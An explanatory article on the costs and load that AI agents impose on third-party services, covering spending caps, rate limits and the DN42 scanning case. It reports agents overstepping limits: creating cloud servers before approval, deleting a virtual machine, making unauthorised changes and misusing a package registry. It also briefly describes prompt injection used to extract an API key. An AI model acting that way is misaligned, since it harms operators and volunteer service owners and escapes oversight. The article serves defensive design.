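# Side effects of AI agents on third-party systems: costs, load and dependency risks

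## What counts as a side effect on someone else's system

Side effects on third-party systems are the costs and changes that an AI agent causes on services its operator uses but does not own, beyond what the task required and the operator intended. An agent that moves a meeting may also send notices to people outside the company. An agent that repairs a program may rent a server to test the repair and leave it running. The services range from commercial clouds that charge by the hour to software archives and wikis that volunteers run on donations. People have caused similar problems with careless scripts for decades. But a script's actions are written down in advance, so someone can review them before it runs, which is usually not possible with an agent.

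### How an agent acts

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through tools until it judges a task finished. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe one turn of the loop in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*. The model receives a user's request or feedback from its surroundings, then decides what to do. If it decides to use a tool, for instance to query a database or execute code, the tool's output goes back to the model as new input. Without tools, a language model only produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools as the model's main connection to the outside world, and counts anything from a calculator to a desktop computer as a tool.

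The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, passes on the model's requests and returns the results. To get tomorrow's forecast, for example, the model writes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a tool and the values to give it. The harness reads the request, contacts the weather service and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. The model can reach the network only through the harness, so the harness is the natural place for a limit. A *hook* is a fixed program that the harness runs before or after a tool call and that can block the call. One hook might reject any command to rent a server above a certain size. An instruction to the model not to rent large servers is weaker, because the model may fail to follow it.

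The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent and whose credentials it uses. Credentials are passwords and keys, especially API keys, which are secret strings that identify an account to a service. (An API is the interface through which one program uses another.) The service treats a request that carries the operator's key as the operator's own and charges the operator's account for it. Keys also tend to permit more than any one task needs. For example, a key that lets an agent list servers often lets it create and delete them too. The *service owner* is whoever runs and pays for the third-party system, including volunteers.

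### Packages, manifests and registries

Agents that write software also affect outsiders through the code they bring into a project. A package is a bundle of reusable code with a name and a version number. A project's *dependencies* are the packages written by other people that it needs in order to build or run. Programmers download packages from a *registry*, a public service such as PyPI for the language Python or npm for JavaScript. RubyGems.org has been the central host for the language Ruby since about 2010, according to *A brief history of RubyGems.org*.

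A project lists its dependencies in a file called the *manifest*, along with the versions it accepts, often as a range such as any release from 4.2 up to but not including 5.0. An installation program picks one exact version within each range and records its choices in a *lockfile*, so that the next person who installs the project gets the same code. Packages in the manifest are direct dependencies. They usually need other packages, which need others in turn, and all of these are transitive dependencies. When an agent adds one line to a manifest, it may therefore bring in dozens of packages that nobody chose by name, listed in a lockfile that few people read.

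### The edges of the definition

A *side effect* is a cost or change that the task did not require and the operator did not intend. If the task was to send 500 text messages, the charge for 500 messages is not a side effect, even if the price surprises the operator. If the operator told the agent to rent an extravagant server, the cost of the server is not a side effect either, because the operator chose it.

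Deciding what a task calls for is harder, because instructions seldom list everything they permit. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), by researchers at Macao Polytechnic University and three other institutions, lists the changes the user authorised in each of 201 test tasks and counts every other completed change as "collateral damage". Under this rule, an agent with permission to move one meeting in a series causes collateral damage if it cancels the whole series. The lists make the boundary explicit, so other researchers can dispute individual entries. But the rule covers only actions that change stored data. An agent that reads the same page 50,000 times changes no stored data but can still cost the page's owner money, so a definition for third-party systems has to be wider.

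Side effects are separate from task failure. A task fails when the requested result is missing, which can happen without disturbing anyone, and an agent can do damage even when it succeeds. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) gave agents the full set of tools for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and reports that the model GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software on the provider's hardware. The deletion was irreversible, and it would have been a side effect whether or not the rest of the task came out right.

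An attack by an outsider does not count as a side effect either. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads (prompt injection), or can take the operator's key and use it for something other than the operator's task. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes a case at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An attacker got an agent to reveal an API key, then over three weeks used up $600,000 of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. Staff did not notice, partly because METR's normal work consumes so much. On a usage chart this would look much like a runaway agent, but METR had to shut out an intruder, whereas the operator of a runaway agent has to restrain a program that is entitled to use the key.

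Sometimes the operator intends the harm. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports on an agent whose operator had directed it to break into the AI company Perplexity. At its peak the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. An agent accidentally stuck in a loop could put the same load on a server. The service owner sees only the requests, so they may be unable to tell whether the load is deliberate until someone traces the operator.

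It can be hard to separate a side effect from an attack when an agent misuses a service to finish a harmless task. In May 2026, a flood of packages led RubyGems.org to suspend new sign-ups. OpenAI later said that its agents had used the platform to reach the internet for "benign tasks", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. RubyGems holds that its own data do not prove that AI agents made the packages, as Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı* reports. Researchers also found code in some packages that was meant to take other users' API keys. If OpenAI's account is right, this was a side effect by the definition above, since the operator did not intend it and retrieving public information did not require it. To the registry's staff it was also an attack, and both descriptions seem correct. The definition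 depends on what the operator intended, not on how serious the conduct was.

Whether a load counts as unintended can also change over time. An operator who learns that an agent is overloading a volunteer's server and lets it keep running can hardly still call the load unintended.

### Where the idea comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "negative side effects" to AI safety. Its example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for that, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might damage. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent pursuing it would cause a major disruption for even a tiny gain on the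 task. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, and a disturbance is more likely to make them worse than better.

Their robot learned from a numerical reward, whereas the operator of an agent today usually types an instruction. An instruction such as "add a weather display" doesn't mention other people's servers, much as the robot's reward didn't mention the vase. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how research on the problem has moved from formal penalties on a robot's effects to tests of language-model agents on simulated tools.

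Amodei and colleagues also connected side effects to the economic idea of an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision, such as the neighbours who breathe a factory's smoke. They argued that people really want to avoid negative externalities, and that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for this, since there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. When an agent uses a third-party system, a needless bill to the agent's operator is a side effect but not an externality, and the operator has every reason to prevent another. If the cost instead falls on a volunteer who runs a free service, the operator may never hear of it, and so has much less reason to change anything.

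### Sorting side effects by mechanism and by bearer

A classification therefore needs to record both how a side effect happens and who bears it. The rows below list four mechanisms, and the columns list the people affected.

| Mechanism | Operator | Service owner | Other users | Later maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Charges for needless calls or oversized servers | Billing disputes and refunds | Colleagues find the shared budget gone | Subscriptions that nobody can explain |
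| Consumption of shared capacity | Blocked or slowed account | Extra bandwidth, hardware and staff time | Slow service, closed sign-ups | Code that repeats the excess on every run |
| Changes of state | Lost or altered data | False records and stray accounts to clean up | Wrong information, unwanted messages | Resources and settings of unknown purpose |
| Components left behind | Security holes, crashes | Continued demand for versions and functions due for removal | Exposure to flaws in the product | Upgrades, replacements and removals |

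The rows overlap. For example, an agent that creates a server and accidentally leaves it running changes the system's state and also adds spending every day afterward.

Public evidence probably leans towards effects on operators rather than on third parties. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on hand-graded problem reports about coding agents from GitHub, the site where many developers keep their code. It lists 48 incidents of financial loss, most of them caused by an agent reserving more computing resources than the job needed. It also quotes a report of a left-behind component, a package for Amazon's storage service that an agent added without checking that it worked in the project's environment. The program crashed when it ran. People file such reports when something has gone wrong for them and they know that an agent was involved. A registry volunteer who pays for extra bandwidth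 often knows neither fact, so the 48 incidents reflect what operators noticed and don't show how often agents waste money, especially other people's.

### Why a test of task success misses side effects

A test of task success compares the result with the request. A side effect is by definition something the request did not mention, so the test has nothing to compare it with.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to the end of another and renumbers all the lines, and that can run several times without adding the same text twice. The agent meets the last condition by emptying the source file after the first run. The task test passes because the merged file is correct, but the user has lost the original. Chen and colleagues call this outcome "harmful success". On their 150 tasks, leading agents finished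 95% correctly on average, but only 37% both correctly and without the particular harm that each task was built to reveal. Agents can therefore score almost perfectly on task completion and still cause harm on many of the tasks. The researchers kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had already done the harm, so the 37% is not an estimate for everyday work.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tests agents on tasks closer to ordinary office work, using simulated email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models each attempted the 201 tasks, and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included an unauthorised change. Some of these runs involved deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask a question first and any change before asking counted as a violation. Without those requests, the figure falls to 4.1%, which is probably the better estimate of how often an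 agent does the job and also does something extra. An operator comparing models on task success alone would have seen almost no difference between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, which met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs. But DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

A passing test does not rule out an attack either. *Silent Egress* (2026) shows that a hijacked agent can write the accurate summary it was asked for and, in the same run, cause harm through its network tools.

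Side effects on third-party systems are also harder to check because much of the evidence is elsewhere. Chen and colleagues could check for the emptied file because it was in the same test environment as the merged one. But a cloud bill arrives at the end of the month, and an overload is recorded in the service owner's logs, which the operator cannot read.

### An invented example

This example and its prices are invented. A local newspaper's website gets 20,000 page views a day. Its operator asks an agent to show the town's current weather on the front page, and gives it the site's code and a key for a paid forecast service. Twenty minutes later, the page shows a small cloud and a temperature that passes the operator's test, which compares it with an official reading.

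The agent's code requests a new forecast every time someone opens the page. At $0.002 a request, 20,000 views a day cost $40, or $1,200 over thirty days. A forecast up to ten minutes old would have served readers just as well, and requesting one every ten minutes would take 144 requests a day and cost about $8.64 over thirty days. The task required roughly that much spending, and the other $1,191 is a financial side effect that the operator pays for.

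Before each forecast request, the code also sends the town's name to a free lookup service run by volunteers to get the town's coordinates. The coordinates don't change, so the code could have looked them up once and saved them. Its 20,000 lookups a day use shared capacity that the volunteers pay for, and other users wait longer when the service is busy.

While working out what the key permitted, the agent changed the state of the forecast service by registering a weather station called "test" in its public directory, and it never deleted the entry. Other customers may find the station in their search results until someone on the service's staff works out that it does not exist.

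The agent added an icon package to the manifest to draw the cloud. The version it added was three years old and had a security flaw that was already public. The package also brought in nine transitive dependencies. Readers of the site are exposed to the flaw as long as the package stays, and the next maintainer will have to find out what the ten packages are for before they can safely remove them.

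The operator will see the $1,200 on an invoice within a month, but no sign of the lookups, the false station or the flawed package will appear in the operator's accounts or on the front page.

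## Capping what an agent can spend

Most of the limits operators set on agents would not have prevented the newspaper's $1,200 forecast bill. The agent worked for twenty minutes, and its use of the language model might have cost a few dollars. The other charges came later, from code the agent had left on the website, which used a key to another company's service.

An agent can run up three kinds of charges. Language model providers charge for *tokens*, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Paid third-party APIs charge per forecast, text message or minute of video. Cloud providers charge for the servers and other resources the agent creates, usually for as long as they exist, so the charges continue after the agent has stopped.

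A spending limit covers only the charges it tracks. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, gives the example of Helicone, a tool for restricting what an operator spends on models. Helicone can cap the number of requests or the amount spent, but only for calls to model providers. When an agent rents a server, the request goes to the cloud provider, so Helicone doesn't count it. Kelly concedes that Waxell's own budget policy has the same gap, since it works from records of model calls. A cloud budget misses model charges if the operator buys the model from a different company.

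### What a loop costs

A model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the harness normally resends the whole history of the run each time. Suppose that the fixed prompt (the instructions and the descriptions of the tools) has c tokens, and that each call adds k tokens of model output and tool results to the history. The first call sends c tokens, the next sends c + k, and call number i sends c + (i − 1)k. Over n calls the input comes to

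nc + kn(n − 1)/2 tokens.

If a run starts with a 10,000-token prompt and makes 200 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, the prompt accounts for 2 million input tokens and the resent history for 39.8 million. FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026-08-27* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several companies, cut its prices for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A million input tokens now cost $4, and a million output tokens cost $20. The run's 41.8 million input tokens therefore cost about $167. The promotional price runs until at least 21 November 2026. At the earlier price, which works out at $5 per million input tokens, they would cost $209.

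The model's output adds little to the cost here. Even if the model wrote all 2,000 added tokens itself, the output over 200 calls would add only $8.

The number of calls matters much more, because the formula squares it. An agent that makes 400 calls uses 163.6 million input tokens and costs about $654, nearly four times as much as one that makes 200. The first call costs 4 cents and the 200th costs $1.63, so an agent that gets stuck late in a run wastes money much faster than one that gets stuck at the start. Retries also count as calls, and they add load to the service being called.

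Some harnesses shorten the history when it grows too long. If the harness never sends more than 100,000 tokens per call, 200 calls cost about $72 and 400 cost about $152, so the bill grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls. But the agent may forget what it has already tried and repeat it.

Prompt caching also lowers the bill. The provider stores its processing of the text at the beginning of a call and charges less for that text if the next call begins with exactly the same text. If caching works perfectly in the 200-call example, only 408,000 tokens are charged at full price, and the other 41.4 million are discounted as repeats. Assuming a 90% discount, the run costs $18 instead of $167, and the 400-call run costs $68 instead of $654. Doubling the calls still almost quadruples the bill, so a limit is still needed.

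The harness can also fail to get the discount for cached tokens. In *Ai Agent*, a discussion on the forum for the server software NethServer, one user compares two agents running on DeepSeek models. Hermes paid full price for only 9% of its input tokens. AgentZero paid it for 75%, which the user attributes to the agent rebuilding its context for every request. For the larger DeepSeek model, the user lists prices of $0.435 per million new tokens and $0.0036 per million cached ones. At those prices, the 41.8 million tokens in the example would cost about $1.77 with 9% charged at full price and $13.67 with 75%. These are one person's measurements, and the two agents may have done different work. Still, an operator who budgets for the cached price should check the provider's usage report to see how many tokens came from the cache.

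### The DN42 case

Operators tend to watch their spending on model tokens, but the best-known runaway bill came from cloud resources. An agent ran it up while trying to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Members connect their own machines through encrypted links and use the same routing methods as internet providers. Most of what is known about the case comes from *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by Lan Tian (2026), a DN42 member.

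On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. It called itself "a friendly AI agent" and said its user wanted it to join the network and index it. It asked an administrator to do the registration because its instructions did not let it write code in repositories. It also mentioned a deadline the following week, when its key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire. The volunteers pointed it to the registration guide, closed the request and told it to ask its owner for permission.

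Wanting an index was reasonable. According to Lan Tian's post, members scan the network fairly often, and many don't object if whoever runs the scan announces it, lets others opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports community estimates that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

Tutorial of Life's *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance that quotes Lan Tian at length, reports that after the operator gave permission, the agent proposed hourly scans from five large AWS servers. Each was an m8g.12xlarge, which AWS lists with 48 virtual processors and a connection of 22.5 gigabits per second. The agent put the combined rate at 100 gigabits per second and called the arrangement "unobtrusive". Many of the hobby network's members rent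 small servers with connections of 0.1 to 1 gigabit per second.

The plan could not have worked anyway, because the address range the agent proposed to scan contains about 2^120 addresses. One member estimated that scanning a single block of 2^64 addresses at the full 100 gigabits would take on the order of a thousand years, and the range holds 2^56 such blocks.

The agent created the servers before anyone had accepted the proposal. It then reminded the volunteers several times that the servers were standing by and "consuming credits with each passing hour". The volunteers did not help it to stop, because by then they regarded its purpose as malicious. Lan Tian describes a "silent consensus" in the chat channel to waste the agent's tokens and its operator's AWS money. They asked it to calculate scanning times and set up an opt-out procedure, and got it to build a website that gave each participant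 a colour and a "Happiness Level". One of them sent it to a tarpit, a page of generated nonsense meant to trap AI programs, but the agent reported that the page contained only random words.

After about 24 hours the operator shut the agent down, explaining, "the cost too high and much charges on card". The operator asked the members to accept the proposal anyway and promised to return with a smaller agent, a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. According to Kelly, about an hour later an e-mail to the DN42 mailing list put the AWS bill at $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The members refused. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

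The five servers alone can't account for the bill. Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* lists a server of the same family and four times the size at $8.617 an hour in AWS's Virginia region in April 2026. At a quarter of that price, five servers would cost $10.77 an hour, or $259 for the day. The reported bill averages $272 an hour, about 25 times as much. The operator's later explanation fits the higher figure better. The agent had repeatedly deployed a template for CloudFormation, an AWS tool that creates everything a template lists. Each deployment duplicated the servers, along with load balancers (which spread traffic over several servers) and small functions that run on demand. A member who refused the donation complained of "30 aws servers", but thirty servers of this size would cost only about $1,550 a day at the Virginia price. The remainder could have come from further copies, the other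 resources, outgoing traffic or a more expensive region.

Kelly points out that the original request and the e-mail are behind a sign-in or missing from the public archive, so outsiders depend on Lan Tian and on what the operator chose to report. The operator wanted money, and one member had suspected a scam from the first message, so the bill may have been exaggerated or invented. The members also used delaying tactics, which makes the amount a poor measure of what an unattended agent wastes. But the mechanism is ordinary. An agent with a broad key redeployed a template, and apparently nothing stopped it before the charges reached a credit card.

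### Which other bills can be traced

Warnings about agents often cite larger sums, such as the $47,000 that one loop is said to have cost and a $30,000 bill on Bedrock. These two stories are probably best treated as unconfirmed unless whoever repeats them can point to a named operator, an invoice or a statement from the provider. Kelly and InfoQ both discuss runaway spending at length and mention neither story, but this is only weak evidence that the stories are false.

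The reports with an identifiable source tend to involve less money. An executive named Jenkins told Fortune (2026) that he spent $1,000 on tokens in one weekend, and complained that Claude has no refund button. He has since sent simple work to cheaper models. The start-up justcopy.ai published an account, summarised by the news collection FeedBagel, of agents that cost it $200 in two hours of testing. Both amounts are self-reported, and some people may not disclose embarrassing bills, so these reports can't be used to estimate a typical loss.

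Some well-documented bills have nothing to do with agents. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend Became a £11,550 Google Cloud Bill*, Wang describes a training job that a student started herself, so the bill is a warning about cloud pricing.

Bills from stolen keys should also be kept separate from bills run up by an operator's own agent, though InfoQ reports one alongside DN42. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers took its access keys from a server and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the incident, blames two defaults: the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and AWS had removed the setting that kept individual models switched off. No limit inside the agency's own software would have helped, because the attackers never used that software. METR's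 attacker likewise had no reason to respect METR's plans for its credits. A cap at the provider works against both stolen keys and the operator's own agent, while a step limit in the harness works only against the agent.

### Why the alert arrives late

Cloud providers know almost at once when an agent creates a server, but they take much longer to work out the server's cost. InfoQ reports that a request to start servers appears in CloudTrail, AWS's request log, within minutes, while the cost reaches the billing data about a day later. In between, the provider has to measure the usage, match it to a price and add it to the account.

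Budget alerts depend on the slower data. AWS updates the figures in its Budgets tool up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that their costs may pass the threshold before the notice goes out. The underlying billing data may be older still, since AWS promises only to refresh it at least once a day. According to Cloudaware's *Data Health & Freshness*, Microsoft Azure usually updates exported billing data once a day, and Google Cloud does so several times a day. Huawei Cloud says in *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024) that it updates budget figures and alerts every hour.

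The table applies the DN42 average of $272 an hour to different delays.

| Time until the spending stops | Cost |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $68 |
| 1 hour | $272 |
| 8 hours | $2,177 |
| 12 hours | $3,266 |
| 24 hours | $6,531 |

The early rows are probably too high for DN42. If the agent began with one set of five servers and added copies during the day, the first 15 minutes cost perhaps $3 for the servers plus a little for the rest, and an alert at that point would have prevented nearly all of the spending. The delay also has to include the time a person takes to respond. If an alert goes out at midnight, after 15 minutes, and the operator reads it at 8 a.m., it belongs in the 8-hour row.

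As Kelly notes, the public record doesn't show whether the DN42 operator had set any AWS budget alerts, so none of this proves that the alerts failed. The case against relying on them is based on AWS's own update schedule.

AWS can also act on a budget automatically, for example by applying a policy that stops the account from creating more resources. Its free tool, Budget Controls for AWS, can stop or delete existing resources. By default it warns at 80% of the budget and acts at 90%, according to AWS News' *Introducing Budget Controls for AWS* (2025). But it takes its figures from AWS Budgets, which can lag many hours behind an agent's spending. It also covers only certain services, and the owner must label each resource with the action to take.

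### Which providers offer a hard cap

A hard cap blocks further use once spending reaches the limit. The strictest kind compares the cost of each request with the remaining money before accepting it. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes one for customers who rent time on quantum computers. Braket rejects any task that would exceed the budget for that machine, so the money can't run out halfway through an accepted task. This works because Braket can calculate the price of a task in advance, which isn't possible for a server that might run for an hour or a year.

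Several narrower services had some form of cap by the summer of 2026. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports per-user resource limits* (2026) announces a cap on the hours of agent work that each user of Amazon's office assistant may consume. When a user reaches the limit, the service blocks new use but keeps existing content. Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* (2026) announces that customers of the data platform can set a monthly spending limit for its agents and have access revoked automatically when spending exceeds it. Some overspending is possible because access is revoked only after the limit is exceeded. FastPix, a paid third-party video API, lets customers choose between a budget that only warns them and one that pauses their products (*Set a monthly usage budget with alerts and optional hard stop*, 2026). Operators therefore need to check whether a service's "budget" stops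 usage or only sends warnings.

Caps for whole cloud projects are newer and harder to get. McMullin and Gupta (2026) announced a private preview of Spend Caps at Google Cloud in April 2026, in *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era*. When a project reaches its budget, Google pauses the traffic to certain services and leaves the resources in place. The caps cover Google's model services, Maps and two services that run code on demand, but not ordinary virtual machines, so a DN42-style fleet of servers would have kept running. McMullin and Gupta also mention that some companies had been enforcing their own limits by detaching the means of payment from an account.

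AWS has a broader version, which it was still releasing to a limited number of customers in early September 2026. A project's owner sets a maximum monthly cost before tax, and AWS stops all of the project's resources when usage reaches that limit. AWS tells customers that the bill won't exceed the limit, but doesn't explain how it ensures this despite the billing lag. It may absorb some of the excess, since its rules for restarting a stopped project refer to usage "that was not charged". However, the new limit has to be high enough to include that usage, so the customer might eventually pay for it.

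The minimum spending limit is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. The estimate accounts for the resources already running and last month's costs. An operator who wants to limit an agent to $20 therefore has to give it its own project instead of running it in a busy one.

Stopping everything also puts the customer's data at risk, because AWS permanently deletes them if nobody acts within 90 days. Customers can choose gentler measures that begin when AWS forecasts that the project is some days away from its limit. About seven days ahead, AWS blocks new resources, which also prevents a website from adding servers during a busy hour. About four days ahead, it shuts down the most expensive resources. For servers, it keeps copies of their disks but releases their fixed network addresses. If the expensive resource is reserved capacity for a customised model,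 AWS deletes both the capacity and the model, and the customer has to train the model again. Forecasting days ahead is also of little use against an agent that can spend a month's limit in an afternoon.

### Setting the limits

An operator who can't set a project-wide cap has to combine weaker limits, and even with a cap it's better to stop an agent early. The measures below are ordered from planning to testing.

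The first step is to estimate what the task will cost, mainly to show where the limits belong. A trial run of ten or twenty calls gives values for c and k, and the formula then gives the cost of the model for any number of steps. For each paid API, the estimate is the price per request multiplied by the number of requests the task should need. For cloud resources, it is the hourly price multiplied by the longest time they might exist. The five DN42 servers would cost $259 for a day but about $7,755 for thirty days if everyone forgot them. The estimate leaves out anything unexpected the agent does, which accounted for almost the whole bill in the DN42 case.

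The harness can then enforce limits on steps, time and money. A limit of 200 steps keeps the example run to $167 of input, but doesn't cap the cost of a step that rents a server. A time limit stops an agent that would otherwise wait forever, though an agent can spend a lot in a few minutes. For a money limit, the harness should work out the most that the next call could cost and refuse to send it if the total would go over the limit. If it checks only after each call, it will overshoot by one call, or by many when several agents work at once. Ten agents that each check a shared balance of $20 before any of them spends may each treat the full $20 as available. The harness has to reserve money for one agent before it lets the next check the balance.

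The harness can make things worse by stopping an agent at the wrong moment. Suppose an agent has created three servers and reaches its token limit just before deleting them. The operator stops paying for the model but keeps paying for the servers until somebody finds them. So the deletion shouldn't depend on the agent. The operator can require every resource to have a label with the run's name and an expiry time, and schedule an ordinary program to delete expired resources. This program can delete results that someone still wants, so the agent should save them elsewhere as it works.

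The next step is to give the agent a prepaid account with automatic top-up switched off. This is a simple way to cap spending on model tokens or a paid API, and the cap still applies after the agent has finished. It would have caught the newspaper's forecasts, which limits in the harness would have missed. It doesn't cover charges that the service adds up later, or any other account to which the agent has a key. The agent should also have its own account because, as Kelly warns, exhausting a shared key stops every other program that uses it. FastPix's budget covers the customer's whole organisation, so an agent's test uploads could pause the videos on the customer's public website.

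The agent's cloud key should permit only what the task requires. An agent that reads server logs doesn't need to create servers, and a key that expires after an hour also limits the damage if it is stolen. The DN42 operator's plan for a restricted key was sensible in this respect. The promised limit of 100 megabits per second would have protected the members' connections but would hardly have reduced the cost of idle servers. Permissions mostly either allow an action or forbid it, so a key that can create one server can usually create fifty more. Kelly suggests sending the agent's tool calls through a gateway that can hold an expensive one until a person approves it. This works only if the agent has no cloud key of its own, because otherwise it can bypass the gateway.

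If the task needs servers, the operator can forbid the expensive types. On AWS, an organisation can do this with a service control policy, a rule that overrides the permissions of everyone in an account. Schmidt recommends such rules because an agent that can launch only small servers can do less damage. They take effect when the agent makes a request, without waiting for billing data. But they would have only partly limited the cost at DN42, where much of it apparently came from copies. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents an hour each, a thousand small servers would cost $50 an hour. The operator therefore also needs a quota on the number of resources, and the rule should name any other expensive services that the key can reach. InfoQ advises running each agent in a dedicated account, because in a shared account the same rule would also block colleagues who need a large machine.

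Operators should set alerts on an agent's actions and keep spending alerts as a backup. InfoQ recommends an alert for each request to start servers, deploy a template or run a model. For model calls that would mean thousands of messages a day, so an alert on an unusual rate of calls is more practical. Alerts on actions miss costs that grow without a new request, such as outgoing traffic from an existing server, but spending alerts eventually catch them. FinOps Weekly reports that in August 2026 AWS extended its detector of unusual spending to models from other companies on Bedrock, including Claude, so operators who set it up earlier should check that it now includes them. If nobody is on duty at night, the alert should also trigger a program that withdraws the agent's key. This stops new requests but leaves existing servers running, and it may lock out the clean-up program if that program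 uses the same key as the agent.

Operators should test the mechanism that stops spending before relying on it. They can set the lowest available cap on an empty project and run a plain script, instead of the agent, that makes small paid requests until they are refused. They should record how long the refusal took and how far spending went past the limit. The next test is to start a real run, kill the harness halfway through, and check every region for leftover resources. Operators should also check the invoice again some weeks later, because AWS can post certain charges days or weeks after the end of the month, as Cloudaware warns its customers. They need to repeat the test whenever they change the agent's keys or add a paid service, since a new service has no limit unless somebody sets one.

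## Calling shared services without overloading them

A spending cap doesn't protect the volunteers who run the newspaper's free lookup service, because 20,000 needless lookups a day don't bring the operator any closer to the cap. Protecting them requires a limit on the number of requests.

### How a service shares its capacity

Services with many users usually limit each user's requests in two ways. A *quota* caps the total over a long period, such as 10,000 requests a day. A *rate limit* caps requests over a short period, such as 120 a minute, so that nobody can use up the day's quota in a few seconds. Services usually count requests by account or key, so they treat twenty agents on one key as a single user.

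Many services enforce the rate limit with a *token bucket*. (These tokens are unrelated to the text tokens that language models read and write.) Suppose each account has a bucket that holds up to 20 tokens and gains 2 a second until it is full. Every request uses one token, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty. An account with a full bucket can send 20 requests at once and then 2 a second, so it can send at most 20 + 2t requests in t seconds, or 140 in the first minute.

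Suppose an agent sends 50 requests at once, and the service accepts 20 and refuses 30. If the agent resends all the outstanding requests once a second and two succeed each time, the last one succeeds after 15 seconds and 240 further requests. If the agent instead sent the 30 at half-second intervals, it would finish in the same 15 seconds with no further refusals. Some services also count refused requests against the limit, so an agent that keeps resending everything might never finish.

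A service usually refuses excess requests with the HTTP response 429, "Too Many Requests". The response may include a *Retry-After* header, which gives the number of seconds to wait or the time to try again. The harness should read this header first. A wait of 20 seconds suggests a rate limit, but a wait of nine hours probably means the day's quota is gone, so the harness should stop calling the service and report the problem. An overloaded service may also return 503, "Service Unavailable", or nothing at all. Small volunteer services often have no automatic limit, so a lack of refusals doesn't show that the load is acceptable, and their usage rules are a better guide.

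### Where the extra requests come from

An agent that makes 10 requests a minute is well within a limit of 120 a minute. If it splits its task among 20 subagents that each work at the same pace, they make 200 requests a minute in total. This exceeds the limit, although each subagent's rate is normal and none can see the others' requests.

An agent that polls a ten-minute program build, checking every second whether it has finished, sends 600 requests. Checking every 30 seconds takes 20 requests and delays the result by at most half a minute. If the model makes each check itself, the step limit soon ends the loop. But an agent can write a short script to do the polling, and the harness counts that script as one tool call however many requests it sends. The operator can provide a waiting tool that checks at growing intervals and gives up after a set time.

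Agents also fetch the same pages repeatedly. Twenty subagents that each read the same 15 pages of documentation make 300 requests, and an agent may fetch a page again after its harness has cut the text from its history. A *cache*, a store of recent replies that all the agents share, can cut the 300 requests to 15. Subagents that start at the same moment will all find the cache empty, so the cache should hold later requests for a page until the first one finishes. Cached pages need an expiry time that suits how often they change, perhaps ten minutes for the weather and a day for documentation. The cache must store pages that require a login separately for each user, or one customer's agent may read another customer's data.

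Retries multiply when several layers of software each make them. Suppose the client library, which sends requests to a particular service, makes three attempts before it reports an error. The tool wrapper, the harness code around the library, calls the library up to three times, which brings the total to nine requests. When the tool fails, the agent also tries it three times. One failing request has become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and a thousand agents send 27,000 requests to a service that is already in trouble. Three attempts look modest at each layer, and the agent's own record shows only three calls.

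The remedy is to retry in one layer and switch retries off in the others. The wrapper is usually the best place for retries, because ordinary code can enforce a wait there. Stopping the model from calling a failed tool again is harder, though a hook can block a call that exactly repeats the last one.

Most agents seem to give up fairly quickly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on tasks with deliberately broken tools. In 1,535 runs, retrying could not fix the fault. The agent retried the same visibly failing call at most once in 1,322 of those runs, and three or more times in 129, or 8%. Three retries make four attempts. If each attempt went through a wrapper that tried three times, and each of those tries went through a library that also tried three times, the agent would send 36 requests.

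The framework around the model also affects how an agent responds when a tool fails. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) compared three frameworks in 1,350 runs, a third of them with tool faults. Agents built with LangChain or OpenAI's Agents SDK stopped using tools more often than they retried, while those built with the remaining framework tended to switch to a different tool. The researchers flagged 38 runs with retry loops, which averaged about four retries in a row. Nearly all the faults were permanent, so the experiment provides little evidence about how agents handle rate limits, where a later retry would succeed.

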